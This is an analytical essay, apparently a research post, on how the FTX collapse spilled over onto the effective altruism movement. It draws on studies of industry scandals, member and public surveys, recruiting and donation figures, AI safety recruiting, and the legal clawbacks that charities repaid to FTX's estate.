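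The reaction also seems to depend on what people expected. In *Legitimacy Lost and Back to Normality*, Zapata Johansson (2007) studied all the scandals in the Swedish public sector from 1995 to 1997, many of them about money, and then did case studies of four organisations in 2003. The less people expected the wrongdoing, the more strongly they reacted and the more legitimacy the organisation lost. Financial wrongdoing could therefore be especially damaging to a movement whose members are known for giving their money away. But the finding is about the organisation at fault, and a surprising crime could also lead outsiders to treat the culprit as an exception and not blame the rest of the movement.

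Experiments also show that scandals don't always spread. Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, ran three experiments that identified conditions under which a scandal at one brand damages beliefs about competing brands and about the whole type of product.

### Chemical firms before and after Bhopal

The most detailed measurements come from Barnett and King's study of the American chemical industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Managers at other companies said that the public and insurers now regarded every chemical plant as a possible Bhopal. Union Carbide's chairman agreed: "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an obvious reason to say so, since his company would probably gain if others shared the blame.

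Barnett and King searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal, accidents in which nobody was hurt, and accidents that coincided with other important company news, which left 92. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations were from their expected values five days later. The sample contained 735 firms.

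An average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the firm responsible about 1.4% of its market value. Other firms with a plant in the same narrow branch of the industry lost about 0.15%. If an employee died, the firm responsible lost a further 2.6% and the other firms a further 0.83%. In a branch with ten firms of equal size, a 0.15% loss at each of the nine other firms would add up to about as much as the loss at the firm responsible.

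The harm to others changed greatly over time:

| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same branch |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal (December 1984) | about 0.3% |
| Bhopal to the end of 1989 | about 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000 | negligible |

So Bhopal may have harmed the industry's reputation mainly indirectly, by making investors treat later and much smaller accidents as news about the whole industry. If the same is true of a movement, even a minor scandal would harm the other members more after a great one than before it. That would be a reason against the hundred bets in the previous section.

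The improvement after 1989 coincided with Responsible Care, a programme of the industry's main association that required members to inform and consult the communities around their plants. Barnett and King found that companies that joined were no better protected from other firms' accidents than companies that stayed out, but the rest of the industry suffered less when a member had an accident. Earlier research had found that members did not reduce their pollution any faster than non-members, so better conduct probably doesn't explain the change. Barnett and King think neighbours and investors already knew more about members, and so learned less that was alarming when one had an accident.

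The figure of 0.3% rests on very few accidents, because only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal. The study also covers only one industry, one disaster and one programme, and something else that changed around 1990 could account for part of the recovery. Barnett and King did test whether people were just forgetting Bhopal, and found that the passage of time had no significant effect.

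The harm was also limited. Chemical firms with no plant in the branch of the industry where the accident happened did 0.88 percentage points better than firms that had one. Over the whole sample, the average abnormal return after an accident was slightly positive, at 0.14%. Investors evidently distinguished between makers of different chemicals. Outsiders may distinguish less carefully between a global health charity and an AI safety group, since they have less money at stake.

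In the chemical industry, accidents at larger companies hurt other firms less. Barnett and King suggest that large companies have better public relations and can calm the reaction. In the car research, however, the dominant brands caused the most harm. A company's size may therefore increase the harm to others by attracting attention, but also reduce it by helping the company pay for a competent response. Bankman-Fried attracted attention, but after November 2022 he no longer had a functioning company to help him respond.

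Barnett and King also list older studies, which found larger effects. When one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after somebody tampered with packages of the painkiller Tylenol and killed people who took it, so a company can harm its whole industry without doing anything wrong.

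### Misconduct with other people's money

Accidents are a poor model for fraud, which is deliberate and says something about a person's character. Two financial scandals are closer to FTX.

At Skandia, the chief executive, Lars-Eric Petersson, and the board lost their jobs. The scandal also spread to fund companies that had done nothing wrong, which is why Greve and his co-authors called their paper *Undeserved Loss*. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they found no evidence that the fund managers who suffered large withdrawals because of Skandia earned lower returns. Some customers who left during the worst coverage may have missed periods of above-average returns.

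Judging people by their group can be reasonable, as in Tirole's model, but the scandal was a bad guide for Swedish customers to other managers' performance. The customers may have cared more about honesty than returns, however, and a manager's returns do not reveal whether he is honest.

Greve reports that Skandia, the guilty company, took three years to recover, and that customers who had left came back. Innocent companies might recover faster, because they have less to make up for, or more slowly, if nobody tells the public they were innocent.

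The second case is Bernard Madoff's fraud. For years he put his clients' money into his own bank account instead of investing it, and used it to pay those who wanted to withdraw. The scheme collapsed in December 2008. Charities, universities and wealthy individuals disclosed that they had invested more than $20 billion with him, according to a summary by Gurun (2016), one of three economists who studied the aftermath.

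December 2008 was also the middle of a financial crisis, when people had many reasons to withdraw their investments. To separate the effect of Madoff's fraud from that of the crisis, *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) compared communities where he had many victims with communities where he had few. The crisis affected both, but in the communities with many victims, residents later withdrew money from investment advisers and increased their bank deposits, and advisers exposed to the shock of the fraud were more likely to close.

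Advisers who also offered services that build trust, such as financial planning, had fewer withdrawals, while those who were in a position to steal from their clients lost more business. Clients were asking, roughly, whether their adviser could do what Madoff had done and whether they knew the adviser well enough to rule it out. This fits Tirole's reasoning that the harm falls mostly on people whom outsiders can't check.

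The evidence also indicates that distrust spread through social networks. Anybody in America could read about Madoff, but people who lived in the same areas as his victims reacted more strongly. A national opinion poll could easily miss this effect. If the collapse of FTX spread distrust in the same way, it would have most affected people who knew its customers, employees or grantees, many of whom were already in the movement or close to it.

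Stoffman acknowledged to Newswise that the researchers could not follow individuals from an adviser to a bank. They could see only that money left advisers and arrived in banks in the same areas. Some of it may have belonged to victims who needed cash, not to neighbours who had lost trust. Communities with many victims may also have differed from others in ways that mattered after 2008. Still, a need for cash does not easily explain why clients penalised advisers who could have stolen from them.

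### When others gain from the scandal

Banks gained deposits after Madoff's fraud was exposed. They also looked after other people's money, but savers evidently saw them as different from advisers. A scandal can therefore hurt organisations that outsiders consider similar to the culprit and help those they consider an alternative.

The same scandal can hurt some competitors and help others. When American consumers considered moral failures by Japanese and German brands, they became less inclined to buy other brands from the same country and more inclined to buy American ones. The consumers grouped brands by nationality, and this determined which ones benefited. These were indirect effects on what people said they intended to buy, which is weaker evidence than sales.

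The boundary between a failed member and the rest of its group can also break down if there are too many failures. When one American state prohibited alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states because demand moved there. But when too many neighbours had prohibited it, the number of local breweries fell too, because brewing had begun to look illegitimate. A single failure may help competitors as long as people see it as local.

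On average, however, rivals seem more likely to lose. Across 121 scandals over 35 years involving celebrities who endorsed products, the sponsors' competitors also lost stock market value, though less than the sponsors did. The harm was greater in industries whose companies were more alike. Some competitors gained despite the average loss, which is consistent with the chemical results, where the closest neighbours did worst.

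For altruists, the harm depends on where the money and people a movement loses go instead. If a donor who distrusts effective altruism gives the same amount to an equally good charity outside it, the world is no worse off, even though the movement loses the donation. The world is worse off if the donor keeps the money or gives it to something much less effective. Similarly, AI safety does not lose a researcher when a student avoids the movement but still works in the field. The d in the formula should count only the lost good that nobody else does instead, which makes it smaller than the drop in a movement's popularity.

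### A movement with no list of members

Companies differ from a movement in several ways, and the differences don't all point in one direction.

Barnett and King could look up which firms made which chemicals, and so could investors. Nobody keeps such a list for effective altruism. Some organisations within it have staff or members, but many people just read the books and donate. Outsiders have to use a person's employer, funder, friends or vocabulary to guess whether they belong. They will miss some effective altruists and include some people who have never been involved. For example, they could easily include an AI safety researcher whose only link to the movement was a grant from the FTX Future Fund.

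Without a membership list, it is also harder to deal with misconduct in a way that outsiders can see. *Sustaining Group Reputation*, which reports a laboratory experiment, identifies two methods available to groups but not to individuals, sharing information about members and punishing them internally. A loose movement can do some of both by passing on warnings and refusing people jobs, grants and invitations. But it can't expel anyone, and someone whom every organisation has quietly dropped can still call himself an effective altruist in an interview.

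A movement's work is also harder to check than a company's product. A car buyer can inspect the car, but a donor to research on AI risk can't easily tell whether the research reduced the risk. Such donors rely more on trust, so a loss of trust should do more harm. The results on investment advisers support this, since their clients also had trouble checking what they were paying for.

The Catholic Church is the nearest case to a group held together by beliefs. According to *Organizational Wrongdoing as the "Foundational" Grand Challenge*, sexual abuse scandals in the United States and elsewhere led to a loss of trust and a sharp fall in the number of members. Some of those who left abandoned religion altogether, while others joined more extreme congregations. So some people blamed religion as a whole, and others blamed only this Church, whose rivals then gained members. The comparison with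 FTX is limited because the Church is a hierarchy with bishops who could be held to account, it had many scandals rather than one, and it was losing members in some countries for other reasons.

Past cases are an even weaker guide to how long the damage to a movement lasts than to how large it is. Skandia recovered in three years. The American chemical industry remained unusually vulnerable for about five years, until Responsible Care began. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators had still not approved a new plant when Barnett and King published their study in 2008, although construction costs may have contributed as much as public fear. These periods vary too much to justify any particular value of T for a movement, and none of them measures how long innocent people in a loose network remain under suspicion.

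Members of a movement can quickly drop its label, a defence that companies mostly lack. A chemical company, for example, can't quickly leave its industry. An AI safety researcher with a good publication record may lose little by no longer calling herself an effective altruist, and she can continue her work as before. But if most of the people who drop the name have strong records of their own, those who keep it will on average be harder for outsiders to judge individually. They will then depend more on the movement's reputation when it is weakest.

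## What FTX did to the effective altruism name and to recruiting

FTX changed the opinions of effective altruists more than those of the public, most of whom had never heard of the movement. The change in members' opinions still mattered for recruiting, because much of the movement's growth depends on members recommending it to others.

### How members reacted

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports how 1,312 effective altruists answered a survey in December 2022, a month after FTX went bankrupt. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, ran the survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which organises the movement's main conferences. Some of the questions were about CEA itself.

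On average, members rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. The fall was statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but Rethink Priorities called it small. In June 2023 Ben West, then CEA's interim managing director, included the result in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a collection of survey findings which concluded that the crash had not much affected attitudes to the movement. One reader objected that average scores on such scales nearly always lie between 7 and 9.5, because anyone who would give a 3 has probably left. Half a point is a large part of that range. According to another reply, 43% of the 951 people who gave both scores were less satisfied than before, 53% gave the same score and 4% were more satisfied. Two thirds of those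 whose scores fell dropped by a single point.

The crisis raised more concerns among members about effective altruism's institutions and people than about its principles. It gave 58% of them concerns about the movement's central organisations, 55% about its community and norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations, compared with 25% about its principles. About 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. Members who gave high priority to long-term risks, including AI, tended to have fewer concerns of every kind, although the FTX Future Fund had paid for work on those risks.

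Rethink Priorities found that 80.1% of those invited to answer the FTX questions did so, close to the 83.1% who had agreed to answer other optional questions before the collapse. So respondents don't seem to have been avoiding the subject. But the comparison leaves out people who skipped the whole survey, as those who had already left the movement in disgust probably did.

The same researchers surveyed 398 members a year later, between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, and published the results in March 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 at the end of 2022. 46% wanted the community to change further because of FTX, while 26% disagreed. 41% agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum and 22% disagreed, although one of the researchers worried that the question's wording was somewhat leading. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further. Trust in 80,000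 Hours may have fallen too, but the change was too small to be sure.

The second survey also gives reason to doubt the first, which relied on people's memory of how satisfied they had been before the collapse. Members whom the researchers could match across both surveys gave an average score of 7.4 in late 2022, but a year later they remembered their satisfaction shortly after the collapse as 6.9. That gap is about as large as the whole fall in the first survey. But people can remember the previous month more easily than the previous year, and scores in the movement's regular survey, which had opened before the news broke, also fell afterwards. The researchers suggest that members may have been remembering a later, lower point, after they had learned more about the fraud.

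By the end of 2023, FTX was one complaint among several. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named it as very important. More people said the same of the movement's choice of causes (22%), its leadership (20%) or its record on diversity and inclusion (19%). Other scandals had followed in early 2023, including one over sexual misconduct by a prominent member. The fall in morale after December 2022 therefore can't all be due to FTX, although FTX may have made some members readier to criticise their leaders.

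Members had also changed how they talked about the movement. In the second survey, 31% had stopped using its name while continuing to promote its ideas or projects, and 15% had stopped promoting it for a time. Far fewer had stopped working on all its projects (4%) or stopped donating (3%), though these two figures are probably too low because people who gave up completely had little reason to answer.

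### What students and the public knew

West's collection includes a survey of university students from November 2022 to February 2023. The interviewers asked students what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. Only 233 had heard of it before. According to the original post, 18 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, or 1.1% of all respondents.

A reader replied that 18 out of 233 was 7.7%, which seemed "not that small". The reply led to a correction, because only 13 of the 18 had encountered effective altruism before. The right figure for students who knew of the movement is therefore 13 out of 233, or 5.6%. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* now gives the number as 13 but still calls it 1.1% of the whole sample. If 18 people were 1.1%, the sample was about 1,640, and 13 people would be about 0.8%.

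With only 233 students, the true share could easily be anything from 3% to 9%. The figure also measures what came to mind first, so a student who thought less of the movement because of FTX might still have answered that it meant giving to charity and that she had heard of it from a friend. The same reader suggested asking people directly what concerns, if any, they had about the movement. The interviews also took place before the publicity of Bankman-Fried's trial in autumn 2023.

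Surveys of the American public gave a similar result. Few people had heard of effective altruism, and about 99% of those who had did not mention FTX. Their attitudes were positive and may have improved after the collapse. But the few people who knew about both effective altruism and FTX rated the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower than the others did. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person in that group rated it lower than about 93% of the others did. The estimate is very uncertain, and people who follow financial scandals may differ from everybody else in other ways.

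These surveys are good evidence that ordinary Americans did not widely come to associate effective altruism with fraud in the first few months, but they are poor evidence about the people the movement depends on. Suppose 20,000 American officials, donors, researchers and students are in a position to fund the movement, work with it or join it. A random sample of 5,000 of the country's roughly 260 million adults would include an average of 0.4 of them, so all 20,000 could turn against the movement without visibly changing the results.

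A national average also dilutes any change in the views of the few people who know enough to have an opinion. If 1% of the public knows a movement and their opinion of it falls by one standard deviation, the average falls by 0.01 standard deviations. Two surveys of 3,000 people each can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.05 standard deviations.

The post offers mainly anecdotes about the groups that matter most. West and his colleagues had heard that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. West thought this plausible, but suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. One reader asked about Bay Area technology workers, machine learning researchers and academics at leading universities, who are more likely to have heard of effective altruism and to be possible recruits. West knew of no plans to survey them.

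Fundraisers reported that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding the movement's own growth. A few others were giving more to make up for FTX's lost money, and most had changed little. The best guess in the post was that FTX had hardly affected fundraising for particular causes. In these reports, losing FTX's own donations was by far the biggest effect, which would make a smaller loss of trust among other donors hard to detect.

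University organisers were not very worried either. In May 2023 they rated their concern about how their campus saw their group at 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX. Both said they had noticed no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn. But organisers are the students who stayed, and they wouldn't necessarily know about someone who read about FTX and decided not to come to a first meeting.

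### Pledges, donors and conferences

Records of people's behavior show a clearer change. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) collected the available figures almost a year after the bankruptcy and found a turning point in most.

One of the clearest signs of the harm is the number of people donating through EA Funds, a platform that pools gifts and passes them on as grants. From its launch in 2017 until December 2022, it had more donors every month than in the same month a year earlier. The number of donors normally rises by about 36% from November to December, when many people make their yearly gifts, but in 2022 it rose by 6%. By September 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year before.

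The movement's newsletter had been gaining 289 subscribers a month and then began to lose 153 a month. After CEA corrected an error in the data, the count looked flat from mid-2023 instead of falling. Visits to the introductory page of the movement's main website fell to their lowest level since 2017, although they may already have been declining in early 2022. The number of active users on the movement's online forum had more than doubled in the year to October 2022, but in August 2023 it was about the same as in August 2022.

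A member of CEA's staff compiled yearly totals in *Estimating EA growth rates* (2023), using projections made in August for the whole of 2023.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendances at EA Global, the main conference series | 2,583 | 4,102 | 3,231 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 1,219 | 1,493 | 831 |
| Donors through EA Funds | 12,438 | 11,042 | 7,800 |
| Participants in CEA's introductory online course | 1,026 | 1,402 | 1,155 |
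| Careers advice calls by 80,000 Hours | 831 | 1,425 | 1,460 |
| Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund | 391 | 824 | 1,045 |

The Long-Term Future Fund is the part of EA Funds that pays for work on AI safety and other long-term causes.

Pledges fell the most, by a projected 44%. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* puts the fall at about 70%, probably because it compares different months. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, thought the 70% figure overstated the damage, because pledges come in bursts after a popular podcast or at the new year. But he agreed that FTX had done more harm than the movement commonly recognised. In his daily figures, new pledgers and donors dropped quite sharply in mid-November 2022.

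Conference attendance is harder to interpret. EA Global selects its participants, so attendance depends on the organisers' budget and the size of the venue as well as on how many people want to come. The organisers also had less money for travel grants in 2023. The number of applications would be better evidence of interest, and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had heard by April 2023 that this number didn't seem affected.

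Interest in 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, fell only briefly. A member of its outreach team replied to the analysis with the charity's own figures, which showed that website visits, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for advice all dipped in the first half of 2023 but had recovered by the third quarter. She thought the FTX crash was plausibly an important cause of the dip. The charity had a larger outreach team than any other organisation in the movement, which may explain why it did better.

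### How much of the fall was due to FTX

The 80,000 Hours reply also argued that 2023 looks bad partly because 2022 was so good. In August 2022 William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book about our duties to future generations, with a large publicity campaign. The movement's homepage had received between 10,000 and 20,000 views a month for years, and reached about 50,000 in October, so some decline was likely even without a scandal.

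A return to normal would explain some of the figures better than others. Conference attendance in 2023 was still expected to be 25% higher than in 2021, and the figure for the online course 13% higher. But the number of new pledges was expected to be 32% lower than in 2021, and the number of donors through EA Funds 37% lower.

The best comparison also depends on what one wants to know. Bankman-Fried's money and fame probably contributed to the 2022 peak, so comparing 2023 with that year counts the loss of benefits he had brought as part of the damage. This is reasonable for a charity that wants to know what it lost in November 2022. Somebody judging whether his bet was good for the movement should compare 2023 with what would have happened if he had never founded FTX, but there is no available figure for that. The 2021 totals are a little closer, but FTX already existed then.

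Yearly figures can also hide a slowdown. The average number of people who logged in to the movement's forum each month was projected to be 48% higher in 2023 than in 2022, although the August figures for the two years were about the same. The growth happened during 2022 and then stopped, but it still raised the 2023 average. A reader of *Estimating EA growth rates* made this point about the data in general, and thought that changes over the year showed recent growth better than yearly levels.

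Donors had other reasons to give less. Bitcoin lost about two thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022, and inflation was high. Freeman noticed that large donations shrank from early 2022, because many of Giving What We Can's bigger donors had made their money in technology or finance. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* defends its emphasis on FTX by arguing that the break came in November 2022, long after crypto prices and inflation had started to hurt, and that a fall in crypto prices can't easily explain why people used a discussion forum less. These are good reasons to think the collapse mattered, but they don't show that people had come to distrust the movement.

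Many organisations in the movement had stopped or cut back recruiting. Giving What We Can paused its campaigns during the most important weeks of its year on the instructions of the board of Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed it. Freeman described this as part of the board's legal response to the crisis. 80,000 Hours spent very little on marketing in the last quarter of 2022, and CEA also reduced its outreach. FTX caused the resulting loss of recruits too, but it came from reduced outreach rather than lost trust.

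The campaigns could resume when the lawyers and the board allowed it, but lost enthusiasm is harder to restore. The keenest donors had become less willing to recommend the pledge to others, and people about to sign had backed away. Freeman thought this reluctance was a more serious problem than the paused campaigns or the general public's awareness of FTX. He attributed it to the later scandals as well as to FTX, and by the autumn of 2023 he had seen no strong signs of improvement.

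### The recovery since 2025

CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) describes moderate declines in most of its programmes in 2023 and 2024, followed by growth of 20% to 25% in 2025. CEA had hoped for growth of 7.5% to 10%. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, writes that CEA adopted its strategy in response to "downward spirals" after FTX that might have threatened the movement's future.

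EA Global had 2,943 attendees in 2025, up from 2,294 in 2024, according to CEA. These figures can't be compared with the 4,102 attendances of 2022, because CEA now counts each person only once a year, however many conferences they attend. The 2025 London conference was the largest EA Global so far. It had 1,596 attendees, 12% more than the year before, according to *A reflection on EA Global London*. The number of people completing CEA's online courses rose from 561 to 769.

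Students also came back. At the universities where CEA runs a pilot programme, 235 people completed an introductory course in 2025, up from 113. CEA reports this as 209% growth, but the correct figure is 108%, and a few other percentages in the same tables are also too high. The groups CEA revived include Stanford's, to which Bankman-Fried had once given his advice about ambition.

Giving also recovered. Giving What We Can's 2025 impact evaluation reports that new pledges to donate 10% of income grew by 24% that year, and trial pledges by 43%. There were over a thousand new 10% pledges, probably still fewer than in 2022. The newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers at the start of 2026, about 7% more than at the end of 2022.

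Part of the growth came from holding more events. CEA held nine of its smaller "EA Summit" events in 2025, up from three, and attendance rose from 409 to 1,095, which is slightly fewer people per event. Use of the forum, which had changed little, was flat. But CEA's spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, so higher spending does not fully explain the growth. CEA describes 2025 as its "first concerted effort" to expand the community since FTX. The movement's numbers might therefore have recovered earlier if somebody had tried sooner, so the length of the decline is not a good measure of how long outsiders stayed suspicious.

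The effective altruism name still makes hiring harder for CEA, which began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, aimed for seven and ended the year with three. CEA gives several reasons, including that few people are suitable and that the damage to the movement's reputation, "real and imagined", makes some candidates nervous. One candidate had been reluctant to apply for any job that would put effective altruism on her CV, but she later applied. Among Americans who know the movement, opinion in early 2025 was largely positive and similar to the year before, though CEA does not claim much credit for that.

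In November 2026, after several difficult years, Robinson told AFP "We're on an up right now". He pointed to attendance at EA Global in New York that October, but AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) gives no number. Robinson has an interest in describing his movement as healthy, but the figures for 2025 support him. He also thought the government's criticism of effective altruism in 2026 had made people curious about it. So even the latest growth may be partly due to interest in AI, as well as to fading memories of FTX.

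### Recruiting to AI safety

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Within months, far more people were worried about advanced AI, and some of them wanted to work on making it safe. Comparing AI safety recruiting in 2022 and 2023 will therefore mix the effect of FTX with the effect of ChatGPT.

ChatGPT probably had a much larger effect. *Estimating EA growth rates* projected that Google searches for existential risk from advanced AI would rise by 269% in 2023, after rising by 42% in 2022. It projected that searches for effective altruism would fall by 21%, partly because news about FTX had inflated them the year before. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, the number of well-received posts about AI was on course to double, from 552 to 1,113.

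Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year entered the field before ChatGPT, that ChatGPT would have raised this to 300, and that the FTX scandal put off a tenth of those 300. The field would have recruited 270 people, and its totals would show strong growth but not the 30 who stayed away. A reader of *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* compared the movement to a company whose shares are flat while its sector rises by 35%. Investors would conclude something was wrong with the company. By this reasoning, effective altruism may have lost more in 2023 than its figures show, because a year of intense interest in AI should have brought it new members.

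The comparison works less well for the AI safety field as a whole, because the surge of interest also created ways to enter the field that had little to do with effective altruism. People who took one of these routes instead still joined the field, even though the movement lost them.

The loss of grants also makes it harder to tell how much the damaged name hurt recruiting. The FTX Future Fund had closed, and Open Philanthropy's grants for bringing people into work on catastrophic risks, which had tripled between 2021 and 2022, fell by about a third in 2023. A student who had no objection to the movement's name might still have failed to find funding for a year of AI safety research.

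Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund don't show clearly whether FTX hurt recruiting. They rose by 111% in 2022 and by a projected 27% in 2023. Growth may have slowed because FTX discouraged applicants, or simply because such a rapid rise couldn't last. Applications may have kept rising because ChatGPT had attracted new people, or because researchers who would have applied to the FTX Future Fund now had to apply elsewhere. The fund was on course to make 272 grants in 2023, down from 350 in 2022. As a share of the same year's applications, that is a fall from about 42% to 26%, although some grants go to the previous year's applicants and not all of them are for AI safety. This fund, at least, seems to have been short of money more than of people in 2023.

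Interest in AI safety clearly grew after FTX collapsed, but the scandal could still have turned away a sizeable minority of the people who would otherwise have entered the field, or it could have had no effect on recruiting. The surveys of members weakly suggest a smaller effect, since those who cared most about long-term risks had the fewest concerns. But these members had already joined, and a machine learning researcher deciding whether to enter a field with links to Bankman-Fried might have reacted quite differently.

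Better evidence would split applications to AI safety training programmes by how the applicants heard of them. If applications from people who came through effective altruism grew much more slowly after November 2022 than the rest, that would suggest a loss of trust, provided that the movement's organisations advertised the programmes as much as before. Recruiting could have suffered even if the total number of applications held steady, because the newcomers might have less experience than the people who stayed away.

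## How FTX's bankruptcy created legal costs for charities that had taken its money

When a company goes bankrupt, its property passes to an estate, which gathers what is left and shares it among the people the company owes. The estate can also try to recover money the company paid out before its bankruptcy, which lawyers call a clawback. FTX's estate could demand money back from charities, including those that had known nothing of the fraud.

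Blame for FTX's collapse spread across the effective altruism movement, but clawbacks depended on who had received the money. A malaria charity that called itself effective altruist but never took FTX's money owed the estate nothing. The estate did ask New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, which has no link to the movement, to return $550,000 that Bankman-Fried had given it, according to BeInCrypto.

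### Why an estate can take back a gift

When a company that can't pay its debts gives money away, less is left for its creditors. An English statute of 1570 let creditors undo such transfers. Its modern American descendant, section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, lets a bankruptcy trustee cancel certain transfers that a company made in the two years before it filed. FTX's new managers, led by John Ray, had the trustee's powers. The two-year period began in November 2020, so it covered every grant the FTX Future Fund made.

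The estate can seek to recover a transfer on either of two grounds. The first, actual fraud, requires that the company made the transfer intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The second, constructive fraud, applies whatever the company's intent if it received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in exchange and was in financial trouble, for example because it was already insolvent or the transfer made it insolvent. A gift nearly always meets the value condition.

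According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, the estate must prove insolvency on the balance of probabilities, but must meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove an intent to defraud. Constructive fraud is therefore usually the easier claim against a charity, since the estate doesn't have to show that anyone made a research grant to cheat FTX's customers.

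A recipient that acted in good faith has a defence, but only to the extent that it gave the company value in return. A seminar paper from SBLI, a bankruptcy law institute, notes that this defence applies to both kinds of fraud and that the law does not define good faith. A caterer who sold lunches to FTX could keep the money, because FTX got the lunches. But a charity provides value to other people, such as the children it vaccinates or the students it trains, so even unquestioned good faith may not protect it.

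Congress gave charities some protection in 1998. A bankruptcy estate can't recover a gift on grounds of constructive fraud if the gift was no more than 15% of the donor's gross annual income, or if it was larger but fit the donor's usual pattern of giving. The exception doesn't apply to actual fraud, and it covers only gifts from a "natural person" (a human being), so it didn't cover grants from FTX's companies or its foundation.

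The estate also has a deadline for suing, separate from the two-year look-back. According to Kirkland & Ellis, this deadline is normally two years after a company voluntarily files for bankruptcy, which for FTX meant November 2024. An estate can also use state laws, many of which reach back four years.

### One grant from receipt to demand

Suppose a crypto company gives $600,000 in March 2022 to a small charity that trains AI safety researchers. By November, when the company files for bankruptcy, the charity has spent $450,000 of the grant on salaries, rent and stipends. It still has the other $150,000, plus $100,000 of other savings.

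The following summer, the estate sends a letter demanding $600,000. The charity can prove it knew nothing of any fraud and spent the money as promised, but neither fact reduces the claim. If the company was insolvent in March 2022, the charity owes the full $600,000 but has only $250,000.

Small changes to the story would make a large difference:

| What changes | What the estate can claim under section 548 |
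|---|---|
| Nothing | $600,000 |
| The charity also trained the company's staff, worth $50,000 | $550,000 |
| The company made the gift in October 2020 | Nothing, though state law might allow a claim |
| The donor was a person earning $5 million a year, who later went bankrupt | Nothing, unless the estate proves actual fraud |

Suppose the charity's lawyers think it has an 80% chance of losing and that a trial would cost $300,000. The expected cost of fighting is 0.8 × $600,000 + $300,000 = $780,000, which is more than the $600,000 claim. The charity can still bargain, because the estate can't collect money the charity doesn't have, and a trial would use up what is left. The two sides might settle for $150,000. If the charity has spent $50,000 on legal advice by then, it keeps $50,000 and has gone a year or more without knowing whether it could afford to hire anyone.

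A charity could also argue that the company was solvent at the time of the gift. This argument would have been awkward for FTX's grantees, because Bankman-Fried says much the same in his own defence. They would also have needed to reconstruct the accounts of a group of companies whose founder was on trial for fraud.

### What Effective Ventures repaid

Effective Ventures, which housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, made the largest documented repayment by any charity in the movement. In late 2023 Zachary Robinson, then interim chief executive of its American charity, announced that the American and British charities had together paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

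The following May, the regulator for England and Wales published its own figure. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) reports that Effective Ventures returned $4,246,503.16. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote on the movement's forum that this seemed to conflict directly with Robinson's announcement. He guessed that the Commission had looked only at the British charity, and another user confirmed it. Robinson's figure is higher by $22,540,000, to the nearest dollar. A commenter who had read the court filings said the American charity received the same amount, $22.54 million, in 2022.

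The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, and the estate gave up its claim to that money in the settlement. The commenter thought that the charity probably had no workable defence for the 2022 money but a much better one for the 2018 gifts, which were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy. It would also have been harder to show that Alameda was insolvent in 2018. He thought it plausible that the charity could have saved money by going to court but settled because a public fight to keep FTX's money would look too bad.

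According to the court filings, most of the American money had been meant for CEA and for Longview Philanthropy, which raises money from large donors. Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund were each meant to receive about $750,000. Effective Ventures promised that no new donations would go towards the settlement. Robinson said that all the money came either from FTX originally or from another donor who had agreed to this use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. This protected the projects' budgets, but the other donor could no longer grant the money it contributed to anyone else.

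### The inquiry and the private investigation

The British charity reported the collapse to the Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later and didn't finish it until May 2024.

It found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" and had met their legal duties to protect the charity's property. They set aside the FTX money, which the report gives as £3.3 million and $300,000. The National Crime Agency also granted them a formal defence against money-laundering charges. People who suspect that property is criminal can ask for this defence before they deal with it, because even moving the property might otherwise be an offence.

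The Commission was less satisfied with how the charity was run before the collapse. One trustee was also the chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, so it wasn't always clear whom they were acting for. The charity didn't require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy. It didn't follow its financial rules consistently as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence that the two trustees had acted against the charity's interests or that the charity had mishandled any conflict over FTX's money. Both trustees resigned during the inquiry.

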